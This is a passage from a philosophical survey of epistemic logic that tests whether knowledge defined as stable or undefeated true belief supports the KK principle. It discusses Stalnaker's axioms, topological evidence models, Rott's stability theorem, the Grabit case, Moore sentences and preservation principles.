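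van Benthem and colleagues define safe belief as truth in all the worlds at least as plausible as the actual one. For a single ranking, the theorem of the previous section made this equivalent to stability. Safe belief satisfies the KK principle whether or not all worlds are comparable, because the order is transitive. But once there are gaps, it no longer guarantees stability. If the parcel is on the bicycle, then v is the only world at least as plausible as the actual one, so Ana safely believes that it will arrive today. She would still give up this belief on learning that it was not in a working van. A philosopher who allows gaps therefore has to decide what to keep. Defining knowledge by stability loses the KK principle, and defining it by the worlds at or above the actual one keeps the principle but lets some truths overturn what a person knows.

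### Stalnaker's axioms

One way to avoid this choice is to make no assumptions about rankings and instead state directly how knowledge and belief fit together. Stalnaker does this in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, where he starts from knowledge and adds axioms that connect it to belief. For knowledge he assumes S4, which includes the KK principle. The connecting axioms are these:

| Axiom | What it requires |
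|---|---|
| Bp → ¬B¬p | She never believes both p and not-p |
| Bp → KBp | She knows what she believes |
| ¬Bp → K¬Bp | She knows what she does not believe |
| Kp → Bp | She believes whatever she knows |
| Bp → BKp | If she believes p, she believes that she knows p |

According to Klein and colleagues, the idea behind the second and third rows is that a person can be certain about her own beliefs, which are states of her mind, but has no direct access to truth, which knowledge requires. The last row restricts the axioms to full belief, which Klein and colleagues compare to being convinced of something.

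The axioms imply the same equivalence as the plausibility model, Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, without assuming any ranking. Suppose she believes p. Then she believes that she knows p, so by consistency she does not believe that she does not know it. Since she believes whatever she knows, she does not know that she does not know it either. For the converse, suppose she does not believe p. Then she knows that she does not believe it. Knowing p requires believing it, so she can infer, and therefore know, that she does not know p.

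Replacing B with ¬K¬K in the consistency axiom gives ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p, the principle that turns S4 into S4.2. So Stalnaker argues that S4.2 is the logic of knowledge for someone whose knowledge satisfies S4 and whose full beliefs are consistent and accessible to her by introspection. His axioms don't require her to rank every possibility against every other.

None of the steps just given uses the KK principle. Klein and colleagues remove it from Stalnaker's system and find that the logic of belief is still KD45, in which an agent believes the consequences of her beliefs, never contradicts herself, and has correct beliefs about what she does and does not believe. But the KK principle cannot be derived from the remaining axioms. They prove this with a model of four worlds, and the example of the blank departure board would also prove it. Calm Ana satisfies every axiom in the table, and her knowledge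 satisfies the rest of S4, but she does not know that she knows when her train leaves.

Stalnaker's axioms therefore assume the KK principle, which follows from the stability definition together with a single transparent ranking. According to Klein and colleagues, he accepted the principle only "provisionally". Someone who doubts it can accept everything else he assumes about full belief. To argue for the principle, a defender needs to look at how the agent would revise her beliefs, which the axioms in the table do not cover.

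Dropping the KK principle has much larger effects if one starts from S4.2 and defines belief by Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp. Klein and colleagues show that a person can then believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". This happens when her information leaves open one world in which she knows p and another in which she knows q, but excludes the only world in which she knows both. If accessibility were transitive, that world would be open to her too. She can also be wrong about her own beliefs, although she still cannot believe a sentence such as "p, but I do not believe p". The two ways of setting up the logic therefore agree only if the KK principle holds. Klein and colleagues also conclude that, without the principle, neither resulting kind of belief is strong enough to count as certainty.

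### Stalnaker's objection and the topological reply

Stalnaker rejected the stability definition because S4.3 is stronger than the logic he defended, and there is good reason to think S4.3 too strong. If a person has any false beliefs, then on a single ranking she knows exactly the things she believes more firmly than all of them. She knows p if every world where p is false ranks below the actual one, and she believes p more firmly the lower the highest-ranked of those worlds is. A false belief is false at the actual world, so the highest-ranked world where it is false cannot be lower than the actual one. For one of her false beliefs, that world is the actual one, namely the belief that things are not exactly as they are. So if Ana is very sure that the café opens at eight, and it has just changed its hours, she no longer knows anything she believes less firmly, including unrelated facts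 about her train.

In S4.2 this need not happen. In the four-world model that separated S4.2 from S4.3, she knows p and is wrong about q in one of the two incomparable worlds, and she knows q and is wrong about p in the other. On a single ranking at most one of these combinations is possible, because she must hold one of the two beliefs at least as firmly as the other.

In their 2013 paper, Baltag and colleagues answer that the stability definition does not need the single ranking. They use the evidence models described earlier, in which knowing p requires a true piece of evidence that entails p. The pieces form a *topology*: any two compatible pieces combine into another, and any claim of the form "one of these pieces is true" is also a piece. Someone believes p if every true piece of evidence is compatible with her knowing p.

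The KK principle now follows. Suppose an agent has a true piece of evidence that entails p. In every world where that piece is true, she has a true piece of evidence that entails p, so she knows p. The same piece therefore entails that she knows p, which means she knows that she knows p.

They then prove that this kind of knowledge is undefeated true belief, at least for plain facts. If she knows p and learns a truth, the evidence that entailed p is still true and still entails it, so she still believes p. If she does not know p, then "she does not know p" is itself a truth, and when she learns it, she discards all the worlds in which she knows p. Any evidence that entailed p within the remaining worlds would have entailed p from the start, since p is also true in the worlds she discarded. She would then have known p in every world where that evidence was true, and would have discarded all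 of those worlds. So no evidence for p is left, and she stops believing it. When the topology is *extremally disconnected*, the kind that yields S4.2, S4.2 knowledge is undefeated true belief, and they conclude that Stalnaker's objection does not apply.

This gives up some of AGM's rules for revising beliefs. The 2013 paper reported that the seventh and eighth postulates fail. The seventh is that if she would believe s on learning q and r together, then on learning q alone she would believe that s holds if r does. The eighth is Rational Monotonicity. In the later journal paper, Baltag and colleagues use a better definition of conditional belief and show that only Rational Monotonicity fails. The first seven postulates hold, with consistency required only when she learns something that her knowledge has not ruled out. A weaker rule called Cautious Monotonicity replaces the eighth. If she would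 believe both r and s on learning q, then she would also believe s on learning q and r together.

A more serious problem, mentioned earlier, is that learning a truth can leave an S4.2 agent believing both p and not-p. These contradictions arise only among beliefs that are not knowledge, because the evidence for what she already knew is still true and still rules out the opposite. But in the topological proof, whether a belief survives depends on what she believes after learning, and she has hardly kept a belief coherently if she also believes its opposite.

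The remedy, moving to S4.3, also brings back Rational Monotonicity. Baltag and colleagues add that no smaller strengthening of S4.2 would work. They suggest that earlier writers, including Stalnaker, settled on S4.2 because they had not considered what happens to such an agent when she learns something. The 2013 reply therefore answers Stalnaker's objection to the stability definition only for agents who may end up with contradictory beliefs. Keeping those agents coherent requires accepting S4.3, along with the single ranking's consequences for Ana and the café.

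*The Topology of Full and Weak Belief* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2014) instead allows every topology and adopts a weaker logic of belief, so that updates no longer cause the problem. The logic of knowledge then weakens to S4. The KK principle holds in all three logics, so this part of the dispute does not threaten it.

The principle survives here without a single ranking, although the parcel example showed that it needed one, because the agent's beliefs are different. In the parcel example, Ana has conflicting witnesses and stays undecided between van and bicycle. Topological belief takes account only of *true* evidence, so she always believes the witness who is right, which is the neighbour if the parcel is on the bicycle and the shop if it is in the van. She can still be wrong about a breakdown, since none of her witnesses reported one.

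### Evidence in hand and evidence out there

Whether that description fits anyone depends on what it means to *have* evidence. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, argue that Stalnaker's axioms seem plausible only because they conflate two meanings. "Evidence in hand" is what the agent has already collected. An agent who measures her height as five feet ten, give or take an inch, has evidence in hand that she is under six feet tall. "Evidence out there" is what she could collect, whether or not she ever does.

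The axiom that knowledge implies belief fits evidence in hand, because people should believe what their own evidence entails. It does not fit evidence out there, since a person may have no opinion on something she could easily check. The full belief axiom, Bp → BKp, fits evidence out there but not evidence in hand. Someone can be certain of p without being certain that her present evidence guarantees it, but it is reasonable to ask that she be certain of p only if she thinks evidence for it exists.

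Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore use separate symbols for what an agent knows from the evidence she has and what is knowable from the evidence available, whether or not she has it. They assume that she can tell what evidence she has and everything it entails, so their logic of knowledge is S5, which contains both the KK principle and negative introspection. Their logic of the knowable is S4, where the KK principle becomes the claim that whatever is knowable can be known to be knowable. Stable true belief differs from the knowable because it requires her to believe p already, and from knowledge based on the evidence she has because she cannot always tell when she lacks a stable true belief.

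Once the two kinds of evidence are separated, Stalnaker's axioms no longer suffice to define belief in terms of the other notions, and two more principles are needed. The first is that for any p, the agent believes that either p is knowable or it is knowable that p is not knowable. The second, *weak factivity*, is that if the agent believes p, then not-p is not knowable. In Stalnaker's own system, the matching principle is harmless and means only that nobody believes p while knowing that p is false. But it is far too strong when what is knowable can depend on evidence the agent does not yet have. If the railway has moved Ana's train and put up a notice on the platform, then it is knowable that the train does not leave at nine, and weak factivity implies that Ana, still at home, does not believe that it leaves at nine.

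Topological belief obeys the same principle, because Ana could not know p if a true piece of evidence entailed not-p. So the pieces of evidence in the topological account cannot include everything she might find out. Bjorndahl and Özgün also study weaker logics without weak factivity, in which one can no longer define belief in terms of knowledge and knowability.

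## Which truths may count as further information

The stability definition counts every truth as further information, including misleading and unrelated truths. This kept the proof of the KK principle short, but it also implies that people lack knowledge they plainly have.

Lehrer and Paxson gave the best-known example. Smith sees Tom Grabit, whom he knows well, slip a library book under his coat and walk out. Tom did steal the book. But Tom's mother has said that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. Smith hasn't heard this, and if he did, he would no longer be confident that he saw Tom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the mother is a compulsive liar and John exists only in her imagination. Given these further facts, it seems right to say that Smith knew who the thief was.

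By the stability definition, Smith did not know. The mother's statement is false, but it is true that she made it, and learning that she did would make Smith give up his belief. Any false testimony can undermine knowledge in this way. Epistemologists call such truths misleading defeaters and have looked for a rule that excludes them but still counts the fact that Nogot has no Ford as further information.

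Peter Klein proposed that a genuine defeater does not presuppose, suggest or depend on a falsehood. The mother's words undermine Smith's belief only because they falsely suggest that Tom has a twin. But the truth about Nogot also suggests a falsehood, since the teacher who learns it concludes that nobody in her class owns a Ford. One could reply that the teacher's belief was based on a false belief and Smith's was not. That may be right, but a plausibility order does not represent which beliefs are based on which others.

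Barker (1976), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You?*, starts from the idea that knowledge is indefinitely extendible, meaning that there is always some way to learn what one doesn't know without losing what one does. If Smith learned both what Tom's mother said and that she is demented, he would go on believing that Tom did it. This suggests that a genuine defeater is one that no further truth can neutralise. Applied to belief alone, however, this rule counts far too many beliefs as knowledge, because the whole truth about the actual world restores every true belief. If the teacher learns that Nogot has no Ford and that Havit has one, she again believes that someone in her class owns a Ford, so by this rule she knew it all along. A defender could answer that Havit's Ford gives her a new reason and does not repair the old one, but the stability formula leaves out reasons.

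### What one false belief does

The mother's testimony at least bears on who took the book, but truths about unrelated matters can also make someone lose a true belief. Suppose someone believes p, which is true, and f, which is false. Then it is true that p and f are not both true. On learning this, she has to give up the one she holds less firmly, or both if she holds them equally firmly. So unless she holds p more firmly than f, she loses p, and by the definition she never knew it.

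Hans Rott, who credits this argument to Jacob Rosenthal, proves a general result in *Stability, Strength and Sensitivity* (2004), which Brendel and Jäger (2005) reprint in *Contextualisms in Epistemology*:

An agent knows p if and only if she believes p more firmly than every false belief she has.

The argument about p and f covers one direction. The other follows from where the actual world falls in her ranking, as in the earlier case of the café that had changed its hours.

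If worlds are ranked by a single plausibility ordering, learning a truth can make an agent give up a belief only if that truth contradicts something she believes. If the truth holds in some of her most plausible worlds, those worlds become the only most plausible ones after she learns it, and everything she believed before is true in them. If all her beliefs are true, no truth contradicts any of them, so she knows everything she believes.

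This example uses four of Ana's beliefs on the morning of her journey, with strengths from 1 to 4. A world's total is the sum of the strengths of the beliefs that are false in it, and worlds with lower totals are more plausible. Only the belief about the café, which has strength 2, is false in the actual world, so that world's total is 2.

| Belief | Strength | Is it true? | Does she know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
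| Her passport is in her bag | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Her train leaves at nine | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The café opens at eight | 2 | No | No |
| Her seat is by the window | 1 | Yes | No |

She loses the last belief when she learns that "either the café does not open at eight or my seat is on the aisle". She finds the aisle seat more plausible, so she keeps her mistaken belief about the café and forms a new one about her seat. If she were surer about the café than about the train, she wouldn't know when her train leaves either, and if she were surer about the café than about anything else, she would know none of the four.

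Suppose the café does open at eight. All four beliefs are then true, and if none of her other beliefs is false, she knows all four, even if the one about her seat was a guess. Whether she knows where she is sitting therefore depends on when the café opens, even though her seat and her evidence about it are the same in both cases.

Rott takes it as a basic fact that everybody has some false beliefs at any given time. If so, nobody has the perfect record that would turn all her guesses into knowledge, and each person knows only what she believes more firmly than her firmest false belief. Rott allows that where this limit falls may not be pure luck, since someone who finds the actual world fairly plausible has done well as a believer.

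The theorem also affects Lehrer and Paxson's treatment of the Grabit case. They count a truth as a defeater only if the person is completely justified in believing it to be false, and Smith had no such justification about what Tom's mother had said. If the restriction requires only belief instead of justification, as the stability definition does, it excludes nothing, because only truths that the agent believes to be false can make her give up a belief. So if the mother's testimony would change Smith's mind, he must have believed that she had not said it.

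Some of the true beliefs a person would lose shouldn't count as knowledge. Rott proves that if someone believes everything that follows from her beliefs, she always loses some true belief when she corrects a mistake, unless the correction leaves her omniscient. Suppose the station has twelve platforms, which Ana doesn't know. Because she thinks the café opens at eight, she also believes "either the café opens at eight or the station has twelve platforms", and this is true. When she learns that the café doesn't open at eight, she has to give up this belief, or she could infer the number of platforms without any evidence about it. The definition is right to deny that this belief was knowledge, since she held it only because of her mistake, unlike her belief about her seat, which had nothing to do with the café.

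### The stubborn believer

The theorem implies that Ana could come to know where her seat is by becoming stubborn about it. If she raised the strength of that belief from 1 to 5 without looking at her ticket again, it would be firmer than her mistake about the café, and no truth could remove it. The gambler who cannot be talked out of believing that his horse will win knows it in the same way if the horse does win. If the horse loses, the same stubbornness prevents him from knowing anything he believes less firmly.

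The usual reply is that the definition applies only to people who revise their beliefs rationally. Rott assumes this, and adds that beliefs which survive rational revision seem to have some sort of justification. But if "rationally" means obeying the eight AGM postulates, the reply doesn't exclude the gambler, because he obeys them all. He has an ordinary ranking of worlds, with those where his horse loses at the bottom, and he revises by it correctly. The postulates constrain how a person revises her beliefs, but not which ranking she starts with.

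Gärdenfors and Makinson, two of the founders of the AGM theory, disagreed about how much justification it contains. Gärdenfors argued that one could reconstruct the relation between a belief and its grounds inside the model, while Makinson stressed that the model has no such structure. Rott leans towards Makinson's view. If Makinson is right, the reply works only if rational revision also requires a ranking that fits the person's evidence. This requirement is reasonable, but it brings back the notion of justification that the move from Lehrer and Paxson's definition to the formula had avoided.

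Adding this requirement does not necessarily mean giving up the KK principle. Suppose a person knows p only if her belief is stable and her ranking is well grounded. If the grounding consists in evidence she has in every world of the stack, it is the same in all of them, and the proof still works. If it depends on something she could be wrong about, such as whether her source is reliable, her ranking may be well grounded in the actual world but not in one she finds more plausible. She can then know p without knowing that she knows it, the same difficulty that reliabilists faced.

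### Leaving out the troublesome disjunctions

Perhaps the fault lies with strange truths like "either the café does not open at eight or my seat is on the aisle". Nobody is ever likely to tell Ana this. So one could say that only some propositions are admissible as further information, and change the definition accordingly:

She knows p if and only if p is true and she would believe p on learning any admissible truth.

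The definition must explicitly require that p be true, because "not p" may no longer be admissible information. It also counts learning nothing as admissible, so that knowledge still implies belief.

One could also widen the class of admissible information. Rott distinguishes a critic, who tells the believer truths, from a sceptic, who only points out what might be so. On his account, to accept that p might be false is to keep only those beliefs one would still hold after learning that p is false, which always removes p. If such remarks were admissible, and were true whenever the stack contained a world where p is false, people would know only what is true in every world in the stack, which is the S5 notion again. Rott sets the sceptic aside, and most of the repairs admit less information, not more.

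Suppose the admissible propositions are plain reports about one matter at a time: the passport, the train, the café or the seat. Then Ana does know that her seat is by the window. If someone tells her that the café does not open at eight, the most plausible remaining world is one where she was wrong only about that. She also knows that she knows where her seat is, because no plain report would undermine her belief that she knows it either.

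She is fortunate in this, because her four beliefs are independent of each other. Where reports interact, the KK principle can fail. Here is Smith again, with four worlds in order of plausibility:

| World | Who stole the book? | Has Tom's mother spoken of a twin? | Is she demented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (most plausible) | Tom | No | No |
| n | The twin | Yes | No |
| v | Tom | Yes | Yes |
| w (actual) | Tom | No | Yes |

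The admissible reports are "she is demented", which is true at v and w, and "she has spoken of a twin", which is true at n and v. In the actual world she is demented but has said nothing about a twin, so the only true report Smith could get is that she is demented. He would then take v to be the actual world. Tom is the thief at v too, so Smith would still believe that Tom stole the book. He therefore knows that Tom stole it.

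He does not know that he knows that Tom did it. At v the mother has spoken of a twin, and hearing only this report would make him blame the twin, so at v he does not know that Tom did it. When he hears that she is demented, he comes to believe that he is in v. He therefore believes that, before he heard about her dementia, he did not know who the thief was. An admissible truth has made him give up the belief that he knew, although none could make him give up the belief that Tom did it.

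This could not happen if every truth were admissible. "She is demented or she has spoken of a twin" is true at w, and learning it would leave n as the most plausible remaining world. Smith would then blame the twin, so he would not have known in the first place. This disjunction combines two admissible reports. The KK principle holds whenever the admissible propositions are closed under "or", meaning that if q and r are admissible, so is "q or r".

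To prove this, keep the same plausibility ranking in every world, and suppose that she knows p at w. Let q be any admissible truth at w, and let v be any of the most plausible worlds where q is true. She would believe p on learning q, so p is true at v. Now let r be any admissible truth at v. By closure, "q or r" is admissible, and it is true at w because q is. So p is true in all the most plausible worlds where "q or r" is true. These include the most plausible worlds where r is true, because r is true at v and no world where q is true is more plausible than v. She would therefore believe p on learning r, so she knows p at v. Since v was any of the most plausible worlds where q is true, she would believe on learning q that she knows p. This holds for every admissible truth q at w, so she knows at w that she knows p.

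But closure brings back Ana's problem. Her plain reports include "the café does not open at eight" and "my seat is on the aisle". Joining them with "or" gives the truth that made her lose her belief about her seat. The same problem arises whenever the class contains the denial of a true belief and the denial of a false one that she holds at least as firmly. So excluding such disjunctions preserves ordinary knowledge, but it removes the guarantee that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.

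A class of propositions can be closed under "or" without having this effect if it covers only one subject. Suppose only information about Ana's seat is admissible. Joining two claims about her seat with "or" produces another claim about her seat, so the KK principle holds and the café no longer matters. In Smith's case, if only information about who took the book is admissible, the testimony of Tom's mother does not undermine his knowledge.

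But some truths about other subjects ought to count. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. He believes correctly that he is looking at a barn, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. The truth that defeats his claim to knowledge is that nearly all the town's apparent barns are fake, and this truth is not about the building in front of him. Under a rule that excluded it, both Henry and Smith would have knowledge.

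In Rott's version of the Grabit story, a witness gives up a true belief after hearing a truth, without a strange disjunction or a lying mother being involved. A short-sighted man without his glasses sees Grabit steal a book. He is fairly sure that the thief was Grabit, and even surer that the theft happened at three o'clock, because he looked at his very reliable watch. But the watch had stopped for a while, and it later reset itself by radio signal. Grabit stole the book at half past three, and at three he was having lunch with respectable colleagues. A critic truthfully tells the witness that Grabit did not steal the book at three. The witness trusts his watch more than his eyes, so he concludes that somebody else was the thief.

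By everyday standards, the witness knew that Grabit stole the book. Formally, the critic has told him that two of his beliefs are not both true, but in ordinary language this is a simple report that a man was not in a certain place. Rott thinks it artificial to split the original belief, "Grabit stole the book at three", into a part about the thief and a part about the time. A rule against disjunctions therefore depends on which sentences one treats as simple. Rott still holds that stability captures something important about knowledge, but admits that he does not know how to repair the theory. In *Unstable Knowledge, Unstable Belief* he argues that "stability" is ambiguous and has a conditional structure, so calling a belief stable does not specify what it is supposed to survive.

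### Blaming the theory of revision

Rott had raised two problems for the stability theory: a person with only true beliefs knows everything she believes, and a person with one firm false belief loses knowledge that has nothing to do with it. Mechtenberg (2004), in *The Stability Theory of Knowledge and Belief Revision*, replies that these may be reasons to give up the AGM account of revision that Rott used to state the theory, but not reasons to reject the theory itself.

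She attributes the first problem to an AGM axiom called Preservation, under which people keep all their old beliefs when they learn something consistent with them. Real people also give up beliefs that new information makes improbable without contradicting them. If revision allowed for this, someone whose beliefs were all true could still lose one after learning a further truth, so a lucky guess would not automatically be knowledge.

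This seems right about guesses, but it may undermine the KK principle. Preservation is the simplest case of Rational Monotonicity, the postulate on which the KK principle depended when the agent's order was the same in every world and any truth was admissible. Ana in the parcel example is the kind of agent Mechtenberg wants, since learning a truth could make her lose a belief even when all her beliefs were true, and the KK principle failed for her.

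Mechtenberg treats the second problem differently. She says that when the witness learns he cannot be right about both Grabit and the time, he need not choose between them at once. He can believe one in some contexts and the other in others, and look for information that would settle the matter. One of her two reasons for thinking this is rational is that waiting may keep him from losing a true belief. If he had first learned that his watch was wrong, the news about lunch would not have troubled him. But if he hears about the lunch first, he gives up his true belief about Grabit and, on her account of the steps, does not get it back when he hears about the watch.

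Rott can avoid that last result. He prefers a method of revision that keeps everything the critic has said so far, so the final beliefs depend only on the total information and not on its order. A witness who revises this way would believe in Grabit's guilt again once he heard about the watch. But he would still have lost the belief in between, and the definition requires that no truth, taken by itself, removes it. So Mechtenberg's advice to wait does address the problem, even for someone who uses Rott's method.

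Her other reason comes from the link between belief and action. On her account, a person believes p in a given situation if they are ready to act on p despite the risk of being wrong. She uses Keith DeRose's example of a man who plans to deposit a cheque on Saturday because he was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago. When little depends on it, he acts on the belief that the bank will be open. When a large payment will bounce if he is mistaken, he goes in to check. DeRose says the man believes in both cases that the bank will be open, but knows it only in the first. Mechtenberg says he does not even believe it in the second case.

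She then defines believing p in general as believing it in at least one possible situation, which is too weak for the stability theory. In situations where the witness relies on his watch, he will infer that Grabit is innocent. So he may believe in general both that Grabit stole the book and that Grabit did not, which violates the consistency assumed in every version of the theory. Speaking only of belief in a particular situation would preserve consistency, but the theory would then have to specify the situations in which a belief must survive to count as knowledge. This is much like the question of which truths are admissible.

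### Conditions weaker than stability

A person can also seem to know something and then lose the knowledge. In *Defeasible Knowledge*, Moeller (2014) describes Jack, who reads in *The Guardian* that Manchester United have beaten Chelsea. The report is true, and the newspaper is extremely reliable about football. Shortly afterwards he reads in *The Times*, which he trusts just as much, that United lost. Most philosophers would say that Jack knew the result until he read *The Times*, and that he no longer knows it even if he still believes it. Others suspect that he still knows, although his evidence now makes it very unlikely that he does.

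The stability definition is compatible with neither group's view. If the report in *The Times* would have changed Jack's mind, he never knew the result, even while *The Guardian* was the only paper he had seen. Truths about plain facts can show that someone lacked knowledge, but they can never destroy it. This gives defenders of the KK principle some advantage. Moeller argues that one of Williamson's main arguments against the principle relies on a strong assumption about people knowing what they deduce from what they know. This assumption conflicts with the idea that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, so he thinks the argument reveals that conflict and does not refute the KK principle. Defining knowledge as stable true belief avoids the conflict because it implies that misleading evidence cannot destroy knowledge.

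Those who think Jack did know at first need a condition that tolerates some defeaters. Gilbert Harman's examples suggest that the condition should depend on how close the misleading evidence is. Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She missed a television broadcast, seen all over the country, in which the leader's supporters falsely claimed that the bullet killed someone else. Harman denies that Jill knows about the assassination. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, those who accept this should apparently also say that Tom's mother could have destroyed Smith's knowledge by telling her story in public.

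Das defends a general version of this condition, which he calls safety from defeat. It requires that a knower could not easily have lost her belief to misleading evidence. He derives it from an account on which the way she formed the belief must explain both why it is true and why she still holds it. If Jill could easily have switched on the television, it was partly luck that she still held her belief. A mother who talks only to her neighbours poses less of a threat to Smith.

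Safety from defeat does not imply the KK principle, because misleading evidence against "I know p" may be much easier to come across than misleading evidence against p. Suppose Ana has looked up her train in a current timetable. A colleague who likes to tease her nearly says that the timetable was old and is right about the nine o'clock train only by coincidence. If he had said so, she would still have believed that her train leaves at nine, but she would have stopped believing that she knew it. So she could easily have lost her belief that she knew, but not her belief about the train. In the proof for stable belief, any truth that undermined "I know p" could be used to construct a disjunction that was also true and undermined p itself. But Ana may never be told such a disjunction by anyone, and then it does not affect which beliefs she could *easily* have lost.

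Williamson's claim in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is weaker still. He accepts that new evidence can rationally undermine knowledge, but argues that it is less likely to undermine knowledge than mere true belief. One reason is that mere true belief may rest on a false belief that later comes to light, as the teacher's did. Another is that someone may hold a mere true belief in surroundings full of misleading evidence, as Jill did. So someone whose cognitive faculties are in good order is more likely to believe p tomorrow if she knows it today than if she only believes it truly. He includes the condition about her faculties because dogmatists may cling to their beliefs longer than anyone.

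Williamson's rejection of the KK principle is consistent with his claim about persistence. The claim compares how likely two kinds of belief are to last, and it does not settle what makes any particular belief knowledge. It also goes from knowledge to lasting belief, whereas a proof of the KK principle would have to start from the truth and persistence of the belief that one knows and conclude that this belief is knowledge. Ana's belief that she knows when her train leaves could last for years without being knowledge itself.

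## Learning facts about one's own knowledge

Learning a fact about one's own knowledge may change that fact, unlike learning a fact about trains, cafés or stolen books. Suppose Ana doesn't know which platform her train leaves from, and a guard tells her, "It's platform 4, but you don't know that." He is right when he speaks. If she believes him about the platform, she then knows it, and the second half of his statement is no longer true.

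Philosophers call sentences of the form "p, but I do not know that p" Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore, who drew attention to how odd they sound. They are consistent and often true, but nobody can know one about herself. To know the whole sentence, she would have to know p. But knowledge implies truth, so the second half would also have to be true, and she would not know p. Hintikka explained this in 1962. He also remarked, in a line quoted in the Oxford BPhil thesis *Iteration and Preservation*, that saying such a thing to someone "has the effect of making what is being said false". Ana can, however, come to know that the guard's statement was true when he made it.

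If the guard says instead, "It's platform 4, and you will never know it," she cannot learn even that much. His statement may be true, perhaps because she isn't listening, but it would be false if she came to know it. So some truths are impossible to learn, and a definition that tests beliefs against every truth must use what was true before the news arrived.

### Before the news and after it

The same choice arises for the belief under test. When we ask what Ana would believe on learning that her train leaves from platform 4, we might mean what she would then believe about the situation as it was before she learned this, or as it is afterwards.

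| Statement | Would she believe that it was true before? | Would she believe that it is true now? |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves from platform 4 | Yes | Yes |
| I know that it leaves from platform 4 | No | Yes |
| I do not know that it leaves from platform 4 | Yes | No |
| It leaves from platform 4, but I do not know that | Yes | No |

Conditional belief, B^q p, belongs to the "before" column. Logicians call the change in the "after" column an *update*. Baltag and colleagues explain that conditional belief changes a single occurrence of the belief operator, while an update changes the whole model and therefore the meaning of every statement about what the agent believes or knows.

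The columns match for plain facts, such as which platform it is. The topological theorem that knowledge is undefeated true belief uses updates, so Baltag and colleagues state it only for atomic sentences, which express plain facts. They give Moore sentences as the reason for this restriction.

Without that restriction, the theorem would have an absurd consequence. Suppose Ana knows that she has no idea whether it is platform 4. She could learn the true answer, whichever it is, and would then no longer believe that she has no idea. So if knowledge had to survive every update, she never knew that she had no idea. The same holds for any other plain question, so nobody could ever know that a question was open for her. The "before" reading avoids this problem, because after learning the answer Ana would still believe that she had had no idea.

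The derivation of the KK principle depends on the "before" reading. In that derivation, "she knows p" is a proposition that is true in a fixed set of worlds, and the test is whether any truth could make her stop believing that she *had known* p. Whether she would believe that she knows p *now* is a different test, and the news itself can help her pass it. When Calm Ana heard that a power cut had blanked the departure board, she believed that she had not known when her train left, but she was confident that she now knew.

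### Sentences and propositions

Confusing the two readings has also caused problems in the theory of belief revision. Preservation, the AGM axiom that Mechtenberg blamed, requires a person to keep all her beliefs when she learns something consistent with them. In 1989 André Fuhrmann argued that this is impossible for people who are aware of their own beliefs. Ana, for example, has no opinion on whether it is platform 4 and is aware of this, so she accepts the sentence "I do not believe that it is platform 4". Learning that it is platform 4 contradicts nothing she believes about trains or platforms, so by Preservation she keeps every sentence she accepted, including that one. But she now believes that it is platform 4 and is aware of that too, so she accepts both the sentence and its negation.

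Isaac Levi denied that sentences such as "I do not believe that it is platform 4" can belong to a person's beliefs at all, and Fuhrmann changed the definition of revision. *Iteration and Preservation* describes both responses as overreactions. The platform sentence expresses one proposition before the news and another afterwards, because it is about her beliefs at the time. Preservation is implausible for sentences whose meaning shifts like this. For propositions, it requires only that she go on believing that she *had* no opinion, which she can easily do. The thesis proves that a fully self-aware agent can satisfy Preservation once the language has separate symbols for what she believes and what she would believe on learning q.

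In *Against Preservation*, Mandelkern and Khoo (2018) argue similarly about conditionals. They reject a principle about credences and conditionals that is also called Preservation, and attribute its appeal to a related principle they accept, Local Preservation.

### Preservation of knowledge as a premise

A preservation principle for knowledge leads to the KK principle without any definition of knowledge. Write K^q p for "she would know p on the supposition that q". The principle is:

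Kp ∧ ¬K¬q → K^q p

Under this principle, if she knows p and does not know that q is false, she still knows p after learning q. A 2020 talk abstract from Oxford's Ockham Society announces that the principle entails KK, assuming that one cannot know p while knowing that one does not know it.

The obvious way to argue that knowing implies knowing that one knows is by contradiction. Suppose Ana knows p without knowing that she knows it. Then she has not ruled out "I do not know p". By preservation, she would still know p on learning that she does not know it. She would then know "p, but I do not know p", a Moore sentence, which nobody can know.

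The last step is too quick. What she would know is that p is true and that she did not know it *before the news*. The guard gave her exactly this kind of knowledge about the platform, and there was nothing wrong with it. To get something objectionable, one has to show that she would also know that she does not know p *even given the news*. *Iteration and Preservation* closes this gap, using three premises:

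1. *Normality.* She knows all logical truths and whatever follows from what she knows, and the same holds of what she would know on any supposition.
2. *The qualitative thesis.* If she has not ruled out q, then she knows p on the supposition that q exactly when she already knows "either q is false or p is true".
3. *The ban.* She never knows p on the supposition that q while also knowing, on that same supposition, that she does not know p on the supposition that q.

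Preservation follows from the qualitative thesis, because anyone who knows p also knows "either q is false or p is true". The ban can be slightly weaker, exempting suppositions under which the person would know a contradiction.

The missing step starts with someone who does *not* know p. If she knew p on the supposition that she doesn't know it, then by the qualitative thesis she would already know "either I know p or p is true". Since p is true in both cases, she would already know p. So anyone who does not know p does not know it on the supposition "I do not know p" either. This conclusion follows from the premises alone, so Ana knows it, and would know it on any supposition.

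Suppose again that Ana knows p without knowing that she knows it. By preservation, she knows p on the supposition that she does not know it. On the same supposition, she knows that she does not know p, and therefore that she does not know p on that supposition. The ban forbids this combination, so the KK principle cannot fail.

The proof in the thesis uses a slightly different supposition, "if p is true, I do not know it". With this supposition, the proof does not require the assumption that knowledge implies truth, so it also works for belief, justification and certainty.

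Suppose, for example, that Ana can read a distant station clock only to within a minute. At 8:40 she knows that it is not yet 8:42. But for all she knows it is 8:41, and at 8:41 she could not rule out 8:42. So she does not know that she knows, and the KK principle fails. Now add the supposition that it is either 8:41 or 8:42. She has ruled out 8:42, so on this supposition she knows that it is 8:41. But at 8:41 the same supposition would leave her undecided. So on this supposition she knows both that it is 8:41 and that she does not know, on this supposition, that it is 8:41. The thesis shows that every failure of KK allows a supposition like this.

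### Accepting the KK principle

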